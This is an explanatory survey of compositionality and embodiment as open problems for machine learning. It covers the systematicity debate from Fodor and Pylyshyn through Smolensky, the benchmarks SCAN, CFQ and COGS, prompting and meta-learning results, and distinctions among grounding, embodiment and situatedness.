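# Compositionality and Embodiment as Open Problems for Machine Learning, and Whether General Intelligence Needs Them

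## What compositionality and embodiment mean

Compositionality means that the parts of a whole, and the way they combine, determine what the whole means or does. Embodiment means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses its surroundings and acts on them. Logicians and linguists developed the idea of compositionality, while embodiment comes from psychology, philosophy and robotics. Both are now central to a long debate about machine learning, in which critics have argued that systems that learn from text or other fixed data cannot recombine what they have learned in new ways, and that they lack the understanding people gain by seeing, touching and moving things. Both criticisms are hard to assess as stated, because each covers several abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others.

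### Recombining known parts

We would expect a learner of English who knows the commands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" to respond correctly to "jump twice" the first time they hear it, because "twice" means the same thing after either verb. Lake and Baroni (2018) point out in *Generalization without Systematicity* that a person who learns what the invented verb "dax" means immediately understands "dax twice".

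This small language is compositional because the meaning of "jump twice" depends on "jump", on "twice" and on how they combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the same principle for languages in general, that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Idioms are difficult cases for the principle, since "pull strings" has little to do with string. The principle describes a language, not the person or machine using it. Someone could respond perfectly to a compositional language by memorising every command in it.

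Two other terms, systematicity and productivity, describe the language user. Systematicity means that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". It depends on binding, which means keeping track of which role or property belongs to which object. A learner who registered only the words, and not who loves whom, would take the two sentences to mean the same thing. The learner who moves from "walk twice" to "jump twice" also shows systematicity. Productivity is the ability to understand and produce unboundedly many combinations, including ever longer ones, from finite parts. A learner who has heard only short commands needs it to understand "walk twice and jump and walk and jump twice".

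Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) test systematicity and productivity separately in *Compositionality decomposed*, which matters because a system can have some degree of one without the other. They test systematicity with pairs of words that appeared in a network's training data but never together, and productivity with sequences longer than any in that data. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that the networks of that time handled subtle grammatical patterns in novel forms, which is a kind of productivity, but showed no convincing signs of rule-based compositionality.

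People are not perfectly systematic either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" but may not understand "within a watch". Test designers therefore have to decide which swaps should make sense, and a machine's failure on a swap that would baffle a person is weak evidence that the machine lacks systematicity.

Compositional generalisation, the measurable form of compositionality, is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training, but never together in that way. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) states the condition formally by describing each example as a pair (p, r), where p lists the basic parts and r is the rule that combines them. Let C_train be the set of pairs in the training data and C_test the set in the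 test. A fair test requires C_train ∩ C_test = ∅, so that no test combination appears in training, but every part and every rule in the test must appear somewhere in training. A system that has seen "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" should then turn "jump twice and turn left" into the actions JUMP JUMP LTURN. Failing on "dax twice" because "dax" never appeared in training does not count as a failure of compositional generalisation. Scores also depend on coverage, the share of possible combinations that the training data includes. When coverage is high, almost every new combination closely resembles one in the training data, which makes a good score easier to achieve.

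Tests of compositionality need care because the bare principle excludes nothing. As Hupkes and colleagues explain, a scheme that treats every expression as a single part with its own meaning is plainly not compositional, yet it does not formally violate the principle. So asking whether a neural network "is compositional" means little until someone specifies the parts and the rules. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on compositionality separates process compositionality, where a mind or machine actually carries out the combining steps, from outcome compositionality, where its inputs and outputs merely look as though it did. Behavioural tests measure outcomes, so evidence about process has to come from inside the system.

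### Grounding, embodiment and situatedness

Writers on the body's role in intelligence often conflate three ideas. One is grounding, the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world it stands for. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), a report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop, distinguishes two problems of grounding. The first is how to design a system whose internal symbol for "dog" is linked to perception and movement, so that it can deal with actual dogs. The second is what determines what a symbol or signal means at all. For example, two species of frog could have identical brain circuits and strike at small dark moving patches, but live among different insects, one among flies and the other among ants. The same signal would mean "fly" in one species and "ant" in the other, and nothing inside either frog would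 determine which. Attaching a camera to a computer bears directly on the design problem, but does not by itself answer the question about meaning.

Researchers disagree over what counts as embodiment. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (Roy, Posner and colleagues, 2021) defines embodied intelligence as a purposeful exchange of energy and information with a physical environment, and allows a simulated environment if it enforces physical constraints. A body's physical properties can also reduce the need for computation. Nick Cheney, a roboticist who spoke at the Santa Fe workshop, gave the example of a soft robot hand, which moulds itself to whatever it grips, whereas a rigid hand needs a program to work out the right shape. *4E Cognition* (Newen and Gallagher, 2026) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis that thinking is embodied. In the weak form, understanding the word "kick"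 consists partly of activity in the brain's sensorimotor areas, which handle the senses and bodily movement. In the strong form, features outside the brain, such as the placing of the eyes, are themselves part of cognition. A machine without limbs might conceivably acquire something like sensorimotor representations from data, but it could not satisfy the strong form that way.

Situatedness is learning and acting within an ongoing environment, where what a system does now affects what it meets next. Existing machines show how far these properties separate:

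- **Grounding without embodiment.** A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can attach the word "dog" to photographs of dogs. In the design sense its word has some connection to dogs, though the model has no body.
- **Embodiment without situatedness.** A factory arm that replays a recorded movement has weight, motors and sensors in its joints. If the car door fails to arrive, it welds the air.
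- **Situatedness without embodiment.** A software agent that books flights acts over many turns and adjusts to the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses this example and locates success in the environment: what counts is whether a reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent has announced.

The flight-booking agent is a disputed example of situatedness without grounding, because people disagree about whether its word "flight" connects to aircraft. This disagreement is part of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of explaining how symbols get their meaning.

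### How the machines work

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions and solve problems. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words such as "un", "believ" and "able". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the model as a function p_θ that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. θ stands for the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Training adjusts θ so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in existing text. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

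Most LLMs are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, which lets the calculation at each position draw on the tokens before it, giving some more weight than others. This design doesn't include a grammar or a list of parts, so a transformer that recombines words by rule has learned to do so.

Reinforcement learning adds a different training signal by rewarding a system for the outcomes of what it does. At the Santa Fe workshop, the linguist Chris Potts compared a model that sees only the records of chess games with one that knows which moves are possible, plays against itself and receives a reward for success. Millhouse and colleagues remark that likely chess moves are not the same as good ones. Developers similarly have an LLM attempt a mathematics or programming problem many times, check the results automatically, and adjust the parameters to make successful attempts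 more probable. A model trained this way has learned partly from the consequences of its own output, rather than only from a fixed body of text.

Much of this training goes into step-by-step reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps help because each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can use a result from one line in the calculation on the next, much as a person does with scratch paper.

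The harness is the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and calls to other models. If the model's output requests a literature search, for example, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the text the model continues from. Liu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used by itself, needed many rounds of human guidance on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Without any retraining, the same model reached a correct proof with no human help in a harness that alternates between writing a proof and checking it afresh. Experiments on a model by itself and on the same model in a harness therefore test different systems.

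Work on embodiment also involves vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements, and world models, which are internal models that predict how an environment will change, especially after an action.

### Why either ability might matter

The argument for compositionality is that a learner with finite experience has to handle an endless variety of situations. Lake and Baroni's tests, for example, combine thirteen words into 20,910 different commands. A learner who picks up the words and the rules for combining them needs examples of only a small fraction of these commands, rather than all of them. People also recombine what they know outside language. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning by Analogy* that someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice can picture it from having seen a chicken do so. Roy and colleagues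 make a similar argument about robots. Because the physical world keeps changing, no training set will represent everything a robot later meets, and they conjecture that a bias towards learning general, recombinable rules may be the best protection. Lake and Baroni suspect that the lack of such rules partly explains why neural networks need so much data. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn went further in 1988 and argued that thought must have recombinable parts.

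Arguments for embodiment start from the observation that minds as we know them grew out of perception and action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes a family of theories in which cognitive abilities develop from real-time, goal-directed interaction between an organism and its environment. By picking things up, turning them over, dropping them and following a parent's gaze, a child chooses what to learn from, and can find out what causes what by changing something and watching the result. Roy and colleagues suggest that this loop between acting and inferring may be what lets a learner predict the effects of its actions, whereas passive data would yield only a mapping from inputs to outputs. The participants at Santa Fe agreed that the body matters a great deal in human development, but disagreed about whether a machine could get the same benefit from recordings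 of what infants see and hear. The psychologist Linda Smith thought such training might work, but might not produce an infant's general capacity to learn.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The complaint that machines lack compositionality or embodiment may mean that current systems do not have it, that scaling alone will not produce it, or that general intelligence requires it. People easily move from one of these claims to another, though none implies the next.

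Claims about current systems go out of date and need to be tested on named systems. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states without qualification that the compositional generalisation of LLMs is limited. An experiment in *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) shows how much such claims depend on the model. On web tasks that combine familiar page components, as the number of components rose from three to eight, the success rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 85% to 19%, and that of GPT-4o-mini from 97% to 46%. These drops seem too large to be explained only by longer tasks offering more chances to fail. If each component added the same independent chance of failure, the success rates at eight components would be about 65% and 92%. Combining the components seems to cause further failures. These are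 small models, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the result establishes little about the strongest systems of late 2026.

Scale alone means more data, parameters and computation, with no new kind of architecture, training signal or input. Testing a claim about it requires models that differ only in scale, and there are too few such comparisons. In the web experiment, the paper's own method raised the success rate at eight components to 61% for Qwen3-8B and 88% for GPT-4o-mini. This shows that something other than scale can help, but not whether a larger model would have needed the help. Similarly, if a new model passes an old test after reinforcement learning, with images in its training data and a harness around it, machines can pass the test, but critics who said that scale alone would not be enough may still have been right. At the Santa Fe workshop, the computer scientist Percy Liang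 observed that larger models and larger, more diverse data sets had already overcome many limitations. According to the workshop report, however, it was unclear what would count as merely scaling up, since adding images looks like a difference in kind.

The claim that general intelligence needs one of these abilities covers every possible intelligent system, so no present-day model's failure can establish it. A generally intelligent system without the ability would refute it. For compositionality, much depends on whether the claim is about behaviour or the process that produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry allows that LLMs may handle novel sentences without any compositional processing. If they do, general intelligence might require the behaviour but not the mechanism. For embodiment, much depends on when the body is needed. Patients with locked-in syndrome, who are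 almost completely paralysed, have written books by blinking. Their minds evidently do not require much ongoing movement, but they developed through years of it, so these cases cannot show whether a mind could develop without a body.

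## The argument that thought needs recombinable parts

The best-known argument that minds must have recombinable parts comes from a dispute within psychology. In the 1980s, a growing number of researchers, called connectionists, began to explain thinking with networks of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that such networks could not be the right theory of the mind. They were asking how people and animals think rather than what engineers could build, which limits what their argument can establish about machines.

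### From systematic thought to symbols

The argument starts from the observation that native speakers who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can always say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A tourist who has memorised the first sentence from a phrase book may have no idea how to say the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that thought is just as systematic as language. People who can make one inference can also make others of the same form. Someone who concludes from "John and Mary went to the store" that John went to the store will draw the same conclusion from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store".

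They extend the claim to animals, betting that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They allow for exceptions such as the shape of a predator, which an animal may recognise as a whole without analysing its parts.

An older argument for the same conclusion starts from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences. If a finite brain can do this, it must build the sentences' meanings from parts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted the premise, because hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blame limited memory, pointing out that people do better with pencil and paper and easily follow "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". But the premise still depends on what people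 could understand with unlimited memory, rather than what they actually understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore rest their case on systematicity, which doesn't require this idealisation.

The next step is to explain why thought is systematic. A machine could write expressions on a tape and follow the rule that whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. Because "A and B" physically contains "A", the machine can copy that part out, and the same rule works for "C and D" or any longer expression of that form. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system Classical if its complex representations contain simpler ones as parts and its processes respond to how those parts are arranged. In such a system, the thoughts "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have the same parts, and the same rule builds both.

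A network can also get from "A and B" to "A" if it has one node for each and a connection through which the first excites the second. However, the label "A and B" is only for the reader, and the network would run identically without it. The node itself has no parts, so this connection does not imply a similar one between "C and D" and "C". Fodor and Pylyshyn joke that a network could equally well model a mind that draws such inferences only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays. They argue that spreading each representation over many units does not help, because a representation can have physical parts without having parts that mean something.

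A connectionist could respond by building a network whose representations have meaningful parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to this, but they say it would only show how a brain might implement a symbol system. The VAX, a common computer of the time, was also a network of elements that switch at a threshold, and nobody thought this made its programs any less symbolic. So either connectionist networks lack the structure that explains systematicity, or they implement the theory that connectionism was supposed to replace.

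The weakest step is the claim that only Classical structure can explain systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn support it by saying that there seems to be no other explanation, so finding one would undermine their argument. They also claimed that a network, unlike a machine with a tape, cannot gain memory without a change to its connections. This was reasonable for the networks they knew, but a transformer that reasons step by step can store results in its own text without changing its connections, up to the longest text it can handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that the text is then acting as a tape, and that a model working this way is already partly a symbol system.

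### Smolensky's tensor products

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had never rejected structured representations, and had made numerous attempts to build them. The most exact of these came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who began the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a structure as a set of roles, each with something that fills it. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of loved. Each filler and each role is a vector, which is a list of numbers giving the activity of a group of units. The whole structure s is then

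s = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where fᵢ is the vector for the i-th filler and rᵢ the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second and arranges the results in a grid. The sum adds the grids together, position by position.

We can show how this works with two-number vectors if we hold the verb fixed. Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), lover (1, 1) and loved (1, −1). Adding the vectors for John and Mary would give (4, 3) whoever loves whom, so the binding would be lost, but the tensor products preserve it. In this table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each grid.

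| Sentence | Lover | Loved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | John ⊗ lover = [1, 1; 2, 2] | Mary ⊗ loved = [3, −3; 1, −1] | [4, −2; 3, 1] |
| Mary loves John | Mary ⊗ lover = [3, 3; 1, 1] | John ⊗ loved = [1, −1; 2, −2] | [4, 2; 3, −1] |

To find out who the lover is, we use the vector (½, ½), because it gives 1 when multiplied with the lover role and 0 when multiplied with the loved role. (Multiplying two vectors here means multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results.) Multiplying it with each row of the first sum gives 4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1 and 3 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 2, which is (1, 2), or John. Doing the same with the second sum gives (3, 1), or Mary.

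Smolensky proves that this exact read-out works whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Two-number vectors allow only two such roles, so adding the verb as a third would require longer vectors. Another read-out, which multiplies by the role vector itself, needs less computation but is exact, apart from overall size, only if the roles are at right angles, as they are here. If the lover were (1, 0) and the loved (0.6, 0.8), reading out the lover this way would return John plus 0.6 of Mary. A network that uses this shortcut will mix up fillers whose roles are similar.

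Smolensky's scheme avoids a problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in an earlier proposal, which used one feature for John-as-lover and an unrelated one for John-as-loved. That proposal did not explain why a mind with the first feature should have the second. Smolensky's scheme uses the same vector for John in both products.

It is harder to say whether the grid has John as a part. The numbers 1 and 2 do not appear together anywhere in [4, −2; 3, 1], and every number in the grid depends on both people. Smolensky wanted the network to satisfy many soft constraints at once, so that rules about symbols would describe its behaviour only approximately. He did not want it to implement a symbol system step by step, since he expected the result to be as brittle as existing symbolic programs.

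### Able to be systematic, but not bound to be

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, applied the 1988 dilemma to this proposal. If Smolensky's network works because its processes respond to the parts of its representations, it implements a symbol system, and if they do not respond to those parts, systematicity remains unexplained. Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that a theory must explain why, as a matter of psychological law, people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Showing that a network can be systematic does not explain this, because a network could just as well use Smolensky's sum for "John loves Mary" and four random numbers for "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn had already written in 1988 that a connectionist could decide to build only systematic networks but would still have to explain the mechanism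 by which nature does the same.

The cognitive scientist Hadley noted that if this reasoning is right, it is doubtful that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's. The same reasoning also seems to count against symbol systems. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain our grasp of "the girl loves John" by supposing that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and that English allows any noun phrase on either side of the verb. But a machine whose grammar allowed only "John" before the verb could not understand that sentence, even though it would meet both conditions for being Classical, since its representations would have parts and its processes would respond to them. Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that a Classical theory would need a special restriction to produce such a gap, but so would a network that uses one vector for John in every role. Neither kind of architecture therefore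 guarantees systematicity without some further assumption about how its parts combine, and Fodor and McLaughlin's rejoinder does not favour symbols as clearly as they suppose.

Smolensky later suggested that the vectors encode Classical trees, whose structure explains compositionality "acausally", without causing anything. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, compared this to the offer of a free lunch. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Eric Lormand accepted that the 1988 argument fails but defended its conclusion against the networks offered as counterexamples, including Smolensky's.

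Learning is the obvious candidate for the missing mechanism. A network that must handle many combinations, but lacks the capacity to store each one separately, may learn to reuse their parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave this possibility little attention because they saw learning in networks as the recording of statistical associations. Lake and Baroni later tested the possibility directly in a meta-learning experiment, training a network on a long series of small artificial languages.

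### How systematic are people?

The argument assumes that human thought is systematic. Kent Johnson argued in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004) that even language is not. He starts from a common definition, on which replacing a word in a sentence with another of the same grammatical kind always produces another sentence. English has many exceptions. We can say "John put his gear down" but not "John put his gear", and "John stowed his gear" but not "John stowed his gear down". We can also say "The basket is full" but not "John is fond".

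If we divide words into finer kinds every time a swap fails, the claim that words of the same kind are interchangeable becomes true by definition. A defender might make such a division by replying that "put" and "stow" belong to different kinds.

The examples are weaker evidence against the claim about thought. They concern which strings of words count as English, and a speaker who finds "John stowed his gear down" ungrammatical can easily think about what it would describe. They also don't affect the simple exchange of John and Mary, on which the 1988 argument mostly relies. Johnson argues that thought has similar problems, while Brian McLaughlin defends the systematicity of thought in *Systematicity redux*.

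It may be better to ask how systematic people are, which experiments can measure. Phillips and Halford reported strong psychological evidence that people generalise in the way Fodor and Pylyshyn described. In their simulations, two widely used types of network generalised less well than the human subjects. Networks built on tensor products overcame this limitation. This suggests that Fodor and Pylyshyn were right about many networks of the period, but also shows that tensor products, as Smolensky had proposed, could supply what those networks lacked.

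### Learning from little data

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman gave the argument a more practical form in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) by asking why people need so few examples. Someone who sees a single character from an unfamiliar alphabet can recognise it in other handwriting, draw it, and invent others in the same style. A program that treated each character as a combination of pen strokes could learn a new one from a single example about as well as people do. Their other main example was the video game Frostbite, where a neural network with about 924 hours of play was compared with a person who had played for two. People can also switch goals immediately, for instance by trying to get the lowest possible score, whereas the network would have needed retraining.

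On this view, recombinable parts matter because a learner who already has them only needs to work out how a new thing combines them. The comparison with the network is not quite fair, since the human player had a lifetime of experience and the network started with none. Lake and colleagues acknowledge this, and think that much of what people bring to a new task is what needs explaining. They also list compositionality as one of several ingredients, alongside an understanding of causes and the ability to learn how to learn, so fast learning in a machine would not reveal which ingredient was responsible. They leave open whether the ingredients have to be built in or whether a network could acquire them through training.

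### What would count against each claim

The claim that minds are systematic is empirical. Fodor and Pylyshyn would be wrong if animals often learned to choose the larger square but could not learn to choose the larger triangle, when both shapes were equally familiar and neither had special importance to the animal. A few such cases would not refute them, because they allow for exceptions.

Fodor and Pylyshyn predict that networks without Classical structure will have arbitrary gaps in what they can do. Lake and Baroni test this with their SCAN commands by withholding some combinations from training. One successful network would be weak evidence against the prediction, since Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could happen to be systematic. A better test would be to train many networks from different random starting points and on different samples of the data. If nearly all of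 them handled the withheld combinations, the prediction would be wrong for networks of that design trained in that way. If they succeeded only when the training data covered a large share of the possible combinations, their success would be largely due to the data.

Testing the claim about learning from little data requires a different comparison, between learners with the same earlier experience. The claim would be in doubt if a learner that did not represent the parts separately could learn new concepts from as few examples as one that did. Matching earlier experience is very hard when one of the learners is a person.

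Test scores cannot settle whether networks explain systematicity, because an explanation must show that systematicity follows from the theory. If networks reliably succeeded across many training runs, that would at least show that there is something to explain, but a connectionist would still need to show why that design, learning method and data lead to systematic behaviour.

Testing the claim that a successful network must be implementing a symbol system requires looking inside the network. If researchers could replace the activity that stands for John with the activity for Mary, and the network then responded as though the sentence had been about Mary, this would be evidence that it has parts that causally affect its behavior, as Fodor and Pylyshyn require. There is some evidence that trained networks do represent the parts of a task separately. A network that was reliably systematic without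 such parts would be a counterexample to their argument. Errors can also help reveal the mechanism, because Smolensky's scheme saturates gradually as structures grow, while a memory with a fixed number of slots holds everything up to its limit and then leaves something out.

Current proposals to combine neural networks with symbolic programs often appeal to the 1988 argument, but it gives them limited support. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a symbol system, and they do not claim that training could never produce one. So even if they are right about the mind, engineers may not have to build the symbols in.

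## Tests of recombining known words and rules

Researchers choose a network's training examples to check for the arbitrary gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted. In an ordinary test, they set aside a random share of the examples and train the network on the rest. In a compositional split, they hold back particular combinations of words and rules, but each word and rule still appears in training. A network that has learned the rules should do about equally well on both tests.

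### SCAN

In SCAN, the test that Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, a network has to translate commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. We can work through "jump opposite left after walk around left" one piece at a time:

- "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over: LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
- "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice, to face backwards, and then jumping: LTURN LTURN JUMP.
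- "After" puts the second half of the command first, so the answer is the eight walking actions followed by the three jumping ones.

The network never sees these rules, only commands and the sequences that go with them.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. They tried 180 designs and trained each one five times. Accuracy depended heavily on which commands they held back from training.

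| Split | Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Length | All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| New verb, "turn left" | All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| New verb, "jump" | All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The random split requires little recombination. Even when training covered only 2% of all commands, every test phrase without an "and" or an "after" had already appeared in training, about eight times on average, so the network mostly had to join familiar halves. It got about 54% of the test right with 2% coverage and about 93% with 4%.

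The "jump" split is closest to the "dax" example. During training, the network saw "jump" by itself many times, and saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. It then failed on "jump twice" and nearly every other command that combined "jump" with other words. "Turn left" was easier because commands such as "walk left" also produce the action LTURN, so the network had seen how that action fits into longer sequences. It had seen JUMP only as the output of "jump" by itself. The network's internal state for "jump" was also unlike its states for other commands. Its similarity to them was at most 0.15, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, whereas the state for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to the state for "look" and 0.65 to the state for "walk".

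Lake and Baroni accepted that the training data might have given the network too little evidence to treat jumping like walking, so they added some combined "jump" commands. Adding eight raised accuracy on the rest to 38%, and adding 32 raised it to 88%. A learner that had found the rule should have needed only a few. Even the network that succeeded on "turn left" failed to translate "jump right and turn left", though it could translate "jump right and turn left twice". Fodor and Pylyshyn expected this sort of gap.

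The length split is harder to interpret because it tests more than length. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that commands such as "walk around left thrice" need 24 actions, so none of them appear in training, yet about 80% of the test commands contain a phrase of this form. The split therefore also tests an unfamiliar pairing of "around" with "thrice". It tests whether the network ends its output at the right point, too. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct number of actions, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

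*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. It also cited an experiment by Liska and colleagues in which a few recurrent networks, differing from the rest only in their random starting values, learned to combine functions compositionally. Such networks therefore typically failed, but not always, which is roughly what Fodor and McLaughlin had said about networks in general.

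### CFQ and COGS

Holding back a verb tests only one kind of novelty, which the designer picks by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) aimed to measure novelty across all kinds of combination at once. Their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), has 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, such as "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The network has to turn each question into a database query. A program generated the questions from 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, and recorded which rules it used for each one. Keysers and colleagues call the single rules "atoms" and the ways rules fit together within a question "compounds".

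To compare the training and test sets, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient,

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of the k-th item in training and qₖ its share in the test. The sum is 1 if the two sets have identical shares and 0 if they have no items in common, and the divergence is 1 minus the sum. For atoms α is 0.5. For compounds it is 0.1, which makes it matter more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it occurs. Suppose a compound makes up half of the test but only 1% of training. With α = 0.1 it adds 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.34 to the sum, not far below the 0.5 it would add if it were equally common in both. With α = 0.5 it would add only 0.07.

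An algorithm then sorts questions into training and test sets to maximize compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Keysers and colleagues tested three network designs, including two types of transformer. All three scored between 97% and 99% on random splits, but between 15% and 19% on the maximum-divergence splits. Across a range of splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy and differences in length for only 11% to 22%, so length was not the main obstacle on CFQ.

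*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses gaps between training and test data that make sense to a linguist. A network translates an English sentence into a logical formula, so that "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), where the numbers give the positions of the words. The test has 21 cases with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen are lexical, meaning that a known word appears in a new position within a familiar sentence pattern. For example, the training data might include "A hedgehog ate the cake" but never use "hedgehog" as an object, and the test then includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three cases are structural, meaning that the sentence pattern itself is new. One moves a phrase like "the cake on the plate" from object to subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest clauses or phrases three to twelve levels deep, whereas training stops at two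 levels and people can follow three to five.

The networks got 96% to 99% of ordinary test sentences right but only 16% to 35% of the new combinations, and almost none of the structural ones. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Giving the networks 100 examples of each new word instead of one helped considerably, but only with the lexical cases. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes solving the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates. On that view, only the structural cases test what lets a language produce unlimited sentences.

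### Better training and better prompts

Some of these failures had little to do with composition. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) found that Kim and Linzen had followed the common practice of stopping training when performance on ordinary sentences levelled off. This was too early, because accuracy on new combinations keeps rising long after that. Training for longer raised the transformer's COGS score from 35% to 65%, and a few more adjustments brought it to 81%. The original result was also fragile, since changing the random seed (the number that sets the random starting point) from 1 to 2 reduced the score to 2.5%.

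On SCAN, Csordás and colleagues changed the transformer to represent word order by the distance between words instead of their absolute positions, which helped it stop at the right point. When training included sequences of up to 26 actions, enough to cover some "around left thrice" commands, the best design got every command that required a longer sequence right. With the original limit of 22, it got only 20% right because training lacked that combination. On the hardest CFQ splits, the average score rose only from 19% to 20%.

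A different prompting method gave much higher accuracy on the length split. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, with no further training. A first prompt, with eight worked examples, leads the model to break a command into shorter ones. For example, "look around right thrice and walk twice" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". A second prompt, with 14 examples of translations, has the model translate these in order, adding each answer to the prompt for use in the next translation. The model got 99.7% of the length split right with this method. Without the first prompt, it got 16.2% right, even though it was given the same 14 examples with intermediate reasoning spelled out.

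Zhou and colleagues worked out the decomposition themselves and chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of every kind of SCAN command. The model wrote repetitions in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, so it rarely had to produce a long sequence. The experiment therefore shows that a language model could apply SCAN's rules almost perfectly in small steps, but not that it could discover them. The result also depended on the model, since the older code-davinci-001 scored only 61% with the same prompts. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) explains that eight examples are enough because SCAN's grammar is so small, and extends the method to harder questions.

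### Training a network to recombine

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) first measured how systematic people are on a task, then tested whether a network can become systematic on the same task through practice. They invented a small language whose instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" is three red circles. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" is a blue circle followed by a red one.

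Twenty-five participants studied 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then answered ten new instructions. They gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. About a quarter of their errors came from treating every word as the name of one circle.

The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Lake and Baroni used meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. They trained the network on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. A word might stand for a colour in one task and for an instruction to repeat its neighbour in the next. Because meanings changed between tasks, unlike in ordinary training, memorising them did not help. The network could do well only by working out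 the meanings from each task's examples and combining them.

Lake and Baroni then fixed the network's parameters and gave it the language that the participants had learned, whose grammar had not appeared in training. The network from their most systematic training run answered every instruction correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When they sampled answers according to the network's probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, close to the human figure. The resemblance was partly by design, because they had mixed human-style mistakes into the training answers at roughly the rates they saw in people.

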